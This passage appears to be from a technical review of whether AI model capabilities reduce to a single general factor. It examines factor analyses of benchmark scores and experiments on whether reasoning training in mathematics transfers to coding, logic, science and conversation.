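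Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, repeated the test on newer models, using Artificial Analysis scores as of 6 July 2026. Artificial Analysis runs every test itself in the same way, which removes one source of error in Krakauer's table. The data cover 12 benchmarks and 421 model configurations, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two configurations. Only 96 configurations have all 12 scores. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above the threshold of 1.79 from random data, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. One factor therefore passed parallel analysis, and the result was the same after Zhu removed the effect of release date.

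The general factor's share of the shared variance is less certain than the number of factors. Zhu measured this share by extracting three factors, because a single factor would hold all of the shared variance by definition. The largest factor held 74.5% before the date adjustment and 59.6% after it. The 95% interval for the 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data do not establish that the share fell. Keeping only one configuration per model raised the share before adjustment to 90.2% and the drop to 24.1 points. Using ranks instead of scores raised the share before adjustment to 94.5%.

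### Whether the factor has weakened

Krakauer's main claim is that the general factor rose and then fell. To avoid the time trend, Krakauer divided the models into four periods and analyzed each separately, using the benchmarks above except GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
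| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In Krakauer's account, the factor peaked while every developer took the same approach of training larger models on more data, and weakened as they began to specialise, for example in code or extended reasoning.

The 64% comes from four models. In a four-by-four table of random numbers, the first component explains roughly 60% of the variance on average, so the result is close to what chance produces. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible with so few models and that a second factor cannot be confirmed. The paper's second eigenvalue for this period, 1.88, is also too high, because four standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 4, and a first component with 64% of it leaves at most 1.44.

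The drop from 92% to 80% is better evidence, because the two periods have similar numbers of models, eight and seven. On the five benchmarks, the same periods gave 92% and 77%. Krakauer attributes this drop to real divergence between developers, since a few months is too short for much of a time trend. But a correlation of 0.90 between two benchmarks, measured on eight models, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.98. That interval includes 0.73, the average correlation in the following period, so chance could have contributed to the drop. Saturation could also have contributed, because scores near a benchmark's ceiling differ mostly by luck, which weakens correlations.

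The pooled analysis shows little decline. Krakauer added the models in order of release and recalculated the first component each time. Its share of the variance peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. Krakauer argues that the older models, with their much lower scores, hide the later change. That is plausible, but newer data also show no collapse. Zhu analyzed a larger sample of 409 configurations, at least half of them from September 2025 or later, and the first component explained 79% of the variance in the 96 with complete scores.

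Krakauer also describes a "Great Rotation" of the factor when DeepSeek V3, an open model from December 2024, enters the sample. The weights of the first component turned by 6.4 degrees (a cosine of 0.994), so the old and new weights would give almost the same ranking.

### The split between reasoning and execution

Subtracting the general factor from benchmark scores can produce negative correlations in what remains, even if models make no trade-offs between tasks. Krakauer subtracted the first component from five benchmarks and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. Krakauer concludes that models improve on some tasks at the expense of others. But when five benchmarks have nearly equal weights on a component, what is left for each model must add up to almost zero, so a high value on one benchmark requires low values elsewhere.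 The average correlation then has to be about −1/4.

The differences between the pairs are more informative.

| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation after removing the first component | Correlation after removing release date |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and GPQA Diamond | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K and HumanEval | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| GSM8K and GPQA Diamond | −0.80 | 0.47 |

Krakauer calls MATH and GPQA Diamond a reasoning group and GSM8K and HumanEval an execution group. The grouping appears with either method, but when only the effect of release date is removed, all the correlations are positive, so models that are good at reasoning are usually good at execution too. Part of the grouping was also unstable. Between the second and third periods, the remaining correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13, while that between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond stayed at about −0.75.

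The split may partly reflect differences in test difficulty. Suppose three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, and two tests have difficulties of 1 and 3, both with a discrimination of 2. Under Epoch's equation, the models score 50%, 88% and 98% on the easy test and 2%, 12% and 50% on the hard one. A single capability number determines how each model scores on both tests, yet the tests correlate at only 0.80, because scores on the easy test level off as scores on the hard one start to rise. Two tests of equal difficulty would correlate perfectly. GSM8K consists of grade-school problems and GPQA Diamond of graduate-level questions, so their difference in difficulty could explain some of their weaker correlation.

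### Separating size from capability

Kearns tested whether the general factor in open models merely reflects their size, measured in parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). The 4,395 models in the sample range from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters. Kearns first used an S-shaped curve to predict the score on each of the 19 puzzle sets from size alone. Size explained between 12% of the variance in scores (on Web of Lies, a logic task) and 52% (on Ruin Names, a wordplay task).

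Subtracting these predictions lowered the average correlation between puzzle sets from 0.64 to 0.48. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total variance. Most of what the puzzle sets have in common therefore remains after accounting for size.

Kearns nevertheless concludes that the dominant factor is illusory and best explained as a proxy for size. The main evidence is a two-step statistical model in which an AI model's size partly predicts its capabilities, and those capabilities predict its scores with some error. The three largest factors in this analysis account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, whereas the largest factor in the ordinary analysis accounted for 72%.

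But the two-step model also uses log-odds instead of percentages. Switching to log-odds alone had already split the factor in this way, and adding size changed almost nothing, so the change of scale explains why the dominant factor disappeared. Zhu originally read the thesis as showing that a correction for size had cut the share from 72% to 41%, but later acknowledged the mistake.

A correlation with model size would not make the dominant factor illusory. Size accounted for less than half (47%) of its variation, and larger models may do better on all the puzzles because they are more capable in general.

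Adding model size improved the Akaike information criterion (AIC) by about 3,300 points on the log-odds data. The AIC measures how probable a statistical model makes the data, with a penalty for each estimated parameter, and the penalty for the five extra coefficients was only 10. Absolute fit became slightly worse, with the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) rising from 0.062 to 0.068. The AIC improvement shows that size is informative about capabilities, but it does not help to choose between one capability and several, because the versions with and without size both have five factors.

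For each of the 19 puzzle sets, Kearns also estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18 sets, used the weakest 80% of models to learn how those capabilities related to scores on the omitted set, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error, on the log-odds scale, was 1.16 for the two-step model and 1.47 for an existing method based on principal components. The two-step model did better on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and one set, Temporal Sequences, accounts for about 70% of it.

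Predicting from size alone was much worse, with an error of 3.56. Scores on other puzzles cut that error by more than half, whereas they should have added little if the general factor were only a proxy for size.

Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu used training compute instead, which was available for 58 models. In this group, removing the effect of release date lowered the largest factor's share by 16.5 points, and removing the effects of date and compute together lowered it by 9.3 points. Zhu suggests that date and compute overlap, since later models also tend to be larger.

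Zhu also used prediction to test whether one number was enough to summarize the newer models' scores. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks with many steps. One of them, GDPval, has judges compare models' work on professional assignments. These four did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. Zhu then predicted each of them from the other 11 benchmarks, once with a plain average and once with three factors. The average explained 77% of the variance in the missing scores, and the three factors explained 81%.

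The improvement was statistically clear for the linear prediction method that worked best, and it held for two to five factors. But with two methods based on decision trees, the three factors did worse than the average. The linear method gained about as much on the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to economically valuable work. Zhu's result is evidence against a strict single dimension, but the information lost by using one number is small.

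### How the choice of tests changes the answer

A general factor also depends on which tests researchers include. Suppose that ten benchmarks each measure either mathematics or vision, and that two benchmarks correlate at 0.8 if they are of the same kind and at 0.2 if they are not. The rows of this table differ only in the mix of tests, with the same models and abilities throughout.

| Mathematics tests | Vision tests | Share of first component | Second eigenvalue |
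|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 82% | 0.20 |
| 9 | 1 | 75% | 0.94 |
| 8 | 2 | 67% | 1.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 52% | 3.20 |

Zhu's data cover 96 configurations and 12 benchmarks, and parallel analysis would count a second factor only if the second eigenvalue exceeded 1.57. At that threshold, a single vision test would not register as a second factor, and two would barely do so. Drawing most tests from one category can therefore make abilities look more unified than they are.

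Real benchmark sets have this problem to some extent. Zhu's 12 benchmarks include two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and two members of the τ-Bench family, which tests customer-service agents. Zhu left out MMMU-Pro, the only candidate with images, because requiring it would have cut the complete sample from 96 configurations to at most 66. Haznitrama and colleagues likewise chose benchmarks that had scores for more than 100 models. Such rules make the estimates more precise but favour popular tests over new or specialised ones.

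These analyses also leave out most tasks that people find easy. None of Zhu's 12 benchmarks tests clock reading or counting objects in pictures. The puzzles that Kearns analyzed come from a collection limited to tasks on which no model had yet beaten the average human rater. This excluded abilities that models had already mastered. A single factor in a set of text-only benchmarks also isn't evidence that Claude models' weakness with images is small.

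### Factors that depend on the population of models

The ADeLe Team, which developed a system for rating the demands of tasks, argues that factor analysis is much better suited to people than to AI models. The structure of human abilities is stable over time, and psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of it. But AI developers keep replacing their models, and researchers analyze whatever benchmarks are available.

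Factor analysis can only detect abilities on which the models in the sample differ. If every model in a generation reads about 10% of clocks correctly, clock reading barely contributes to the differences between them, and no factor will represent it. If one developer then trains its models to read clocks, a clock factor could appear in the next study even with the same tests. Factors can also disappear. The contrast that Burnell and colleagues found between predicting text and reasoning would probably be fainter in a sample where every model had instruction tuning.

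The ADeLe Team attributes much of the disagreement about the number of factors to such changes and to narrow sets of tests. It makes the same criticism of Epoch's capability index, whose scale depends on the models and benchmarks in the fit. It also argues that saying models have only one to three underlying capabilities is inconsistent with calling them jagged. This argument is weaker, because jaggedness usually describes how models differ from people, not from one another.

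The team instead defines the abilities before looking at any scores. Its method, ADeLe ("AI evaluation with Demand Levels"), has 18 scales, including reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of various sciences. For each scale, experts wrote a rubric that describes what makes a question more or less demanding. Raters apply the rubrics to every question in a benchmark. The team then calculates how often a model succeeds at each level of each demand, which gives the model a profile on the 18 scales. To predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly, the team compares this profile with the question's demands.

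Unlike factors, the ratings do not depend on which models are in the sample. They can also be used to check benchmarks' labels. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with those that the questions actually require. For nine of the benchmarks, including a civil service exam and the SAT, the two sets did not overlap. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, six abilities were either claimed or measured, but only one was both. Grouping benchmarks by name, as studies of categories such as "mathematics" and "reasoning" do, may therefore hide real differences between abilities or create false ones.

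The team tested ADeLe's predictions for 15 models, from early GPT-3-era systems to OpenAI's o1. The average AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.82 on new questions from tasks the method had already seen. On unseen tasks it was 0.80, ranging from 0.73 to 0.85 across models. Hardy and colleagues obtained 0.90 with one general ability, but their prediction problem was easier because they could estimate each question's difficulty from other models' answers to it, while ADeLe has to work from the question's demands alone.

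Ratings on 18 scales could predict models' answers well even if models differed only in general capability, because prediction would still require knowing how hard each question was, and the 18 ratings could simply be a detailed measure of difficulty. Evidence against a single capability dimension would therefore have to come from comparing the full set of scales with a single difficulty rating for the same questions. The ADeLe Team reports that a single dimension has limited predictive power and that adding the others improves it substantially. One of the scales, Volume, represents how long a task would take a person and was very predictive, which fits METR's later use of time horizons.

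The evidence is also old for this field. The team first published the method in March 2025 and acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. Its profiles may not describe these newer systems well, because some of the scales on which earlier models differed could now be too easy to separate the leading ones.

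## Experiments on whether mathematics training improves other abilities

Correlations between finished models' scores in different domains cannot show why those scores rise together, because developers change many things at once from one model to the next. Researchers can get closer to the cause by training one model in a single domain, such as mathematics, and testing it in others.

### One deep ability or many separate ones

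Greg Burnham, who named the "Claudiness" component in Epoch AI's benchmark data, offers two explanations for why one dimension dominates. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities and work on one doesn't improve the others, but developers pay to raise them all at once because customers want models that can do everything.

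Training on a single task has produced both narrow and broad abilities. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Later, language models trained only to predict the next word of web text beat specialised programs on many language tasks.

Benchmark scores look much the same in the deep world and the contingent world, but training in one domain should have very different effects. In the deep world, a model trained only on mathematics also gets better at coding, law and logic puzzles, while in the contingent world it improves only at mathematics.

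In Epoch's equation, as in the exam and clock example, a rise in C adds to the log-odds on any two benchmarks in a fixed ratio, which should be the same whatever the training data. To support a single dimension, experiments would therefore have to show that mathematics training improves other abilities in that ratio, not just that it improves them.

### How reasoning training works

Training a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text produces a base model, which instruction tuning then usually turns into an instruct model. Reasoning training can start from either. It uses reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check, and each domain needs its own questions and checker. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), which describes a general-purpose reasoning model, lists about 129,000 mathematics problems, where a correct final answer earns a reward of 1, and about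 95,000 writing tasks with requirements that a program can verify. In coding, an answer earns a reward of 1 only if it passes every test.

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the checker scores each one. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

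Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the words in right answers more probable and the words in wrong answers less probable. A limit on each step removes the incentive to change a word's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%. Many versions also add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. If all eight answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The problems must therefore be neither too easy nor too hard.

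The reward depends only on the final answer, so nobody shows the model how to reason. Liu and colleagues cite research suggesting that this training mainly helps models organise abilities they already have, such as planning and checking their work, and adds little to their factual knowledge. If so, we have good reason to expect some transfer, because checking one's work helps in most domains. But checking a legal argument helps little without knowledge of the relevant law.

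The main alternative to reasoning training is supervised fine-tuning, or imitation, in which a model learns to reproduce solutions written by a person or a stronger model. Researchers call this "off-policy" training because the model did not produce the text it learns from. Reasoning training is "on-policy" because the model learns from its own attempts.

### Imitating a teacher or learning from one's own attempts

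*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 open reasoning models with the models they were built from. The 12 benchmarks covered mathematics, other reasoning (such as coding, science and planning) and tasks that need little reasoning (such as following instructions). Most models that did well in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other domains. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred their gains better than models trained by imitation, which often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

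Those models also differed in size, data and architecture, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled test. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, Alibaba's open 14-billion-parameter model, on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained to imitate long solutions by a larger Qwen model, and another received reasoning training with GRPO.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Base model | Imitation | Reasoning training |
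|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 | Harder competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Coding | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Recognising invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

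Reasoning training raised the score on all 12 benchmarks, as expected in the deep world. Imitation training raised mathematics scores almost as much but lowered those on coding and instruction following. A single capability number can't rise and fall at once, so the imitation result is evidence against a single capability dimension. The HaluEval score fell to 2.3%, probably because the model stopped answering in the form the test expects rather than because it forgot what is true.

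Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index, the average relative gain on other benchmarks divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. The index can mislead, and the raw scores are a better guide. A third copy, which imitated solutions written without long reasoning, had an index of 741.5 for other reasoning tasks, against 79.6 for reasoning training, although its scores fell on two of the four benchmarks in that group. Its score on ACPBench rose from 10.7% to 69.3%, a relative gain of 548% that dominated the average.

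To see why the methods differ, Huan and colleagues measured how far training moved each model's word probabilities from those of the base model. On MATH500, the divergence was 0.372 for the copy that imitated short solutions and 0.084 for the one with reasoning training. On IFEval, which doesn't test mathematics, the corresponding figures were 0.283 and 0.019. Imitation also put words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" into a resignation email, as if the email were a mathematics problem.

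The newer version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, attributes transfer to on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own answers, whether through reinforcement learning or supervised learning.

The length of the solutions a model imitates also matters. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of teaching models mathematics. When Mistral-7B, an open model, was trained to imitate short worked solutions, its score on the grade-school problems of GSM8K rose from 40.7% to 72.4%, but its scores fell on six of eight general reasoning tests. DeepSeekMath, which had further pretraining on mathematical text, beat its starting model on six of the eight.

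Training on long solutions gave a different result. LIMO, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate only 817 long solutions to mathematics problems, improved by about 10% in relative terms on GPQA and 12% on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. Its answers also became much longer in other domains, so it seems to have learned to reason at length in general. Zhou and colleagues report that reinforcement learning also produced gains outside mathematics. In preliminary tests, they found that imitation data from coding, logic and mixed reasoning didn't generalise well across tasks, so the poor generalisation of imitation training isn't peculiar to mathematics.

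Differences between the experiments may explain why LIMO showed gains while Huan and colleagues found losses. LIMO was trained from an instruct model on 817 examples, while Huan and colleagues trained a base model on a far larger set. Zhou and colleagues also tested only reasoning, whereas most of the losses Huan and colleagues found were in other abilities.

### Mathematics, code and puzzles

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, gave separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B reasoning training in mathematics, coding or logic puzzles. Mathematics training raised the base model's average puzzle score from 9% to between 21% and 24%, and lowered its average coding score from 67% to between 30% and 64%, depending on the mathematics data. The average is made up of two tests in each domain:

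| Training of the base model | Knights and Knaves | Zebra puzzles | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 0.3 | 70.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepScaleR (competition mathematics) | 26.7 | 21.5 | 82.0 | 39.2 |
| CountDown (arithmetic game) | 21.4 | 21.1 | 23.8 | 35.4 |
| Both | 26.4 | 18.4 | 66.5 | 62.0 |

Most of the puzzle gain comes from the Zebra puzzles, where the base model scored almost nothing. Training on code, with no puzzles, raised the Zebra score to 31.2%, and the instruct version of the model scored 31.5% before any reasoning training. The base model probably failed because it didn't give answers in a usable form, and almost any training fixed that. Knights and Knaves, where the solver works out who is lying, is better evidence that mathematics training helps. That training raised scores by 4 to 9 points in the base model and by 14 to 17 in the instruct model.

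The coding losses are also less general than the averages suggest. Training on competition mathematics raised the HumanEval score by 12 points but lowered the score on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, by 26. If mathematics training simply harmed coding, scores on two such similar tests should both fall. The prompt format may explain the difference, because Li and colleagues gave the model three worked examples on MBPP and none on HumanEval, and they found that a mismatch between the prompt formats in training and testing severely lowers scores. In the instruct model, mathematics training lowered the coding average by only 2 to 7 points.

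Code training improved the instruct model on four of five mathematics and puzzle tests but made the base model worse on four of five. Li and colleagues traced the losses to code data with a rigid structure, which often led the base model to give answers in a form the scoring software couldn't read.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how training in each of four domains affects performance in the other three. They gave Qwen3-4B-Base reasoning training on 5,000 questions from one domain at a time. The table shows the scores at the first and last training steps.

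| Training domain | MATH500 | GPQA (science) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 → 66.3 | 10.7 → 19.6 | 21.3 → 30.3 | 2.1 → 5.9 |
| Science | 41.8 → 62.6 | 9.6 → 36.9 | 22.3 → 25.9 | 1.5 → 3.9 |
| Logic | 36.4 → 60.6 | 8.1 → 21.5 | 21.1 → 97.7 | 2.8 → 6.2 |
| Puzzles | 40.2 → 58.4 | 10.7 → 29.2 | 20.1 → 32.9 | 2.3 → 29.0 |

All 16 scores rose, so every kind of training helped on every kind of test. Training on any of the four domains raised mathematics scores by 18 to 26 points, but only logic data raised logic scores to a high level, and only puzzle data raised puzzle scores much. Yang and colleagues suggest that the base model had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining but few logic problems or puzzles, so any reasoning training could bring out the mathematics it had learned.

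These results fail the test of constant ratios. Mathematics training raised the log-odds by 1.06 on MATH500 and by 0.47 on the logic test. Logic training raised them by about the same amount on MATH500, 0.99, so a single dimension predicts a gain of about 0.44 on the logic test, to a score of roughly 30%. The actual gain was 5.07, to a score of 98%. With a single dimension, no choice of difficulties and discriminations could produce both results.

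The science scores are harder to interpret. GPQA offers four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%, but the model started at around 10%. It must have been giving many answers that the scorer couldn't count, and some of its later gains must come from learning to give valid answers.

Yang and colleagues also trained models in two domains, one after the other. A model trained on science and then mathematics scored 25.4% on science, compared with 38.3% for a model trained on science alone and 40.8% for one trained on mathematics and then science. Additional training can therefore erase part of what a model learned earlier, which would not happen if it simply raised one shared ability.

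### When the model can already reason

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 open models that had received reasoning or similar training with the models they were trained from. The comparison used 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and general reasoning (including medicine, law and finance). On average, accuracy rose by 3.57 points in the domains the training had covered and fell by 1.48 points in the others.

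Results varied widely around these averages. One model gained 46 points outside its training domains, and without it the average change there would be about −5. Another gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 outside it. Six of the 14 models got worse even in the domains they had trained on. The models had different developers, data and training recipes, so the averages alone are weak evidence of what reasoning training does.

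Hu and colleagues therefore trained three models themselves, all from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, each on 40,000 problems from one domain and with the same settings. Mathematics training raised accuracy in mathematics by 3.1 points and lowered it in the other domains by 1.8. Code training raised accuracy in code by 4.2 points and lowered it in the other domains by 1.1. The model trained on general reasoning lost 3.1 points in its own domain and gained an insignificant 0.5 elsewhere. A finer breakdown shows that mathematics and code training each helped in the other's domain, but neither helped general reasoning.

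Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over between tasks that share a reasoning pattern. Mathematics and code both proceed in strict logical steps, while legal and financial questions often require judgement about incomplete or conflicting information. This finding falls between the deep and contingent worlds, because groups of related abilities improve together.

These gains may also be small because the starting model had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. If the benefit that carries over to every domain is mostly the habit of working through a problem, the model had it before the experiment began, and further training could add only domain-specific skill.

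### Results that favour broad transfer

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found much more transfer from a base model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time and varied the source of the prompts and the reward separately. A verifier rewarded only a correct final answer. A reward model, which is an AI model trained on human preferences, scored the whole response without seeing the correct answer.

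| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 79.4 |

Mathematics training raised the HumanEval score by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. Chat training improved coding by as much, and it improved mathematics nearly as much as mathematics training did. This kind of result is expected in the deep world, and it contrasts sharply with the coding losses that Li and colleagues found.

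Much of the coding gain may come from bringing out abilities the model already had. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 32.9% on HumanEval before mathematics training and 87.2% after it, while the 4-billion-parameter version scored 58.5% before training. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to be worse at programming, and a few thousand mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught it to program. Training the 4-billion-parameter version on just 1,000 chat prompts also raised its score to 83.5%, as high as training on 5,000 did.

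Yin and colleagues argue that the gains reflect better reasoning. On MATH500, they found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while correct answers in the wrong format were rare throughout. This supports their claim for mathematics, but the analysis doesn't cover coding.

The model trained on mathematics with a verifier and the one trained on chat scored within a point of each other on MATH500 and HumanEval, but 15 points apart on Arena-Hard, a conversation benchmark where a judge model compares answers with GPT-4's. On another conversation benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, the mathematics model scored 29.9% and the chat model 61.2%. The gap remained when Yin and colleagues used a different judge. On Arena-Hard, it also remained when they corrected for length and formatting. If capability had a single dimension, models that tie on mathematics and coding should tie on conversation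 too.

Training on games also transfers to reasoning problems. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) turned hundreds of games into grids of text characters and trained a copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of them with reinforcement learning. They used the same recipe to train other copies on 100 mathematics problems or 100 coding problems. On 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning tasks, the untrained model got 56.0% right, the copy trained on coding 59.0%, the copy trained on mathematics 62.3%, and the copy trained on games 63.5%.

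Training on games beat training on mathematics by only 1.2 points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.0, and the mathematics curriculum was very small, at 100 problems. Games led in areas such as algebra and graphs, while mathematics led in areas such as geometry and cognition. The changes were inconclusive on MathArena, which tests competition mathematics, and SWE-bench, which tests real software repairs, so the experiment doesn't show that games improve harder, more practical work. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which training on visual arcade games improved scores on benchmarks that combine pictures and reasoning. That kind of transfer would matter for the models' weakness in vision, since all the other experiments here tested text.

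### The argument that reasoning models will generalise

In early 2025, soon after the first reasoning models appeared, Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Why reasoning models will generalize* that their gains would spread well beyond mathematics and code. A language model keeps its knowledge in fixed parameters and produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Writing out its reasoning lets it break a problem into small pieces, store intermediate results in the text for later use, and spend more computation on harder problems. Lambert argued that this skill is useful for almost any task, so training that improves it should help in many domains. He expected ample evidence of this by the end of 2025.

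Some of his evidence came from safety research at OpenAI, where reasoning models trained on safety policies handled unfamiliar safety scenarios well. He also pointed out that DeepSeek-R1 ranked at or near the top of leaderboards as different as creative writing and Humanity's Last Exam. Leaderboard comparisons like this can't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because R1 also differs from its rivals in pretraining data and size.

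Later experiments support part of Lambert's argument. LIMO's longer answers outside mathematics fit his explanation, as do the gains on all 12 of Huan and colleagues' benchmarks. But Hu and colleagues found that transfer can be close to zero or negative. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 also did worse than the chat version on clock tasks in 2025, although Lambert limited his claim to text and was less sure how gains would carry over to other kinds of input.

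Lambert expected superhuman results in domains with checkable answers and smaller improvements elsewhere, producing a "spikey" profile overall. His forecast is therefore compatible with several capability dimensions. Taking "reasoning models generalise" to mean that a single number determines performance in every domain goes beyond what he claimed.

### Why the experiments disagree

The training method accounts for much of the disagreement. Training a model to imitate solutions from another source often damages its other abilities, especially when the solutions are short or numerous, while training it on its own attempts usually does less harm. The starting model also matters. Base models tend to improve in many domains, partly because they learn to reason at length and to give answers that a scorer can read. Models that already do both gain less outside the training domain.

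Differences in testing also make the results harder to interpret. For the same Qwen3-4B-Base model, Yang and colleagues recorded between 36% and 42% on MATH500 at the start of training, while Yin and colleagues measured 71.6%. The lower starting score leaves much more room for apparent transfer. Yang and colleagues' mathematics-trained model scored 66% in the training log and 83% in a later comparison. These differences are as large as most of the transfer effects in these studies, and many of the experiments report only one training run per condition.

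The sources also count subjects at very different distances from mathematics as "other domains". Coding is close to mathematics, Reasoning Gym contains algebra and geometry, and conversation and law are further away. Distance alone doesn't predict the gain. Mathematics training added only 9 points on Yang and colleagues' logic test and 4 on their puzzles, but in Yin and colleagues' experiment it raised the score on Arena-Hard, a test of conversation, from 26.5% to 64.2%. A study's overall conclusion therefore depends partly on which tests it includes.

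### From small models to frontier systems

Most of these models have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and the training runs are short. Yin and colleagues' runs on the 4-billion-parameter model took about three hours each on one eight-processor machine. Leading developers train much larger models on far more problems in many domains at once. Larger models may transfer skills better because they know more, and a broad mix of problems may teach more general habits than 5,000 questions of one kind. Li and colleagues found that mixing domains often gave more balanced results, though not reliably. These experiments therefore don't show how much transfer to expect in the leading models.

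Some conclusions are more likely to apply to larger models. The experiments show that reasoning training can raise one ability a great deal and another hardly at all, and the same could happen there. They also show how a broad gain can come from a one-time change. Frontier models have already learned to reason at length, so they resemble Hu and colleagues' starting model more than a base model. If the comparison holds, learning to reason may have contributed to the faster progress after 2024, but more mathematics training now would improve other abilities less than the first round did.

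The leading developers don't publish the data needed to test this. Burnham points to their heavy spending on specialised training environments for particular industries as evidence for the contingent world, since they would have less reason to pay for accounting problems if training on mathematics also improved accounting. But he acknowledges that developers could be spending this money even if reinforcement learning transfers very well between tasks. He proposes testing models on something unusual that they could not have trained on and checking whether the score follows general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models have trained on.

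### Partial transfer and a single dimension

A single number per model clearly fails to account for the results of these experiments. Logic training and mathematics training raised scores on the same two tests in very different proportions, and models that tied on mathematics and coding were far apart in conversation. Partial transfer alone would not contradict a single dimension, because benchmarks differ in discrimination, meaning how strongly their scores respond to ability.

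A model with a general ability plus narrower ones fits these results better, as it did in Hardy and colleagues' analysis of individual questions. Reasoning training seems to improve a general ability that helps with most text problems, while training on a domain's own data adds skill that stays mostly within that domain. Van der Maas and colleagues' mutualism model could also explain why gains in one ability help others, but it assumes that abilities only help one another, which is hard to reconcile with the drop in science performance after mathematics training.

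A single index can still describe frontier models well if developers train them in every domain at a similar pace. Burnham sees no limit in principle to that strategy, given enough data and computing power. In a contingent world, however, developers have to pay for each improvement separately. Forecasters who extrapolate the index therefore assume that developers will keep spending on the abilities the forecasters care about. A domain that developers neglect, or for which they can't build a good checker, could fall behind while the index keeps rising.

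## Capabilities that improve at different speeds

Trends since late 2024 can help show whether AI has improved at a similar pace in every domain. The headline figures make these trends look clearer than they are, because several tests became too easy during that time and others changed their questions or scoring.

### What a doubling time implies

Researchers often measure the speed of improvement by how long a model's time horizon takes to double. A horizon that doubles every 4 months grows by a factor of 8 in a year, while one that doubles every 8 months grows by a factor of about 2.8. If both start at one hour, after two years the first reaches 64 hours and the second reaches 8.

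As in the exam and clock example, a single capability can make one domain always double twice as often as another. It can't change that ratio, which would happen if, for example, the faster domain went from doubling every 4 months to every 2 while the slower one stayed at 8. Detecting such a change requires a test in each domain, with both tests covering the same two periods, and most of the tests people cite are too new for that.

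### Mathematics

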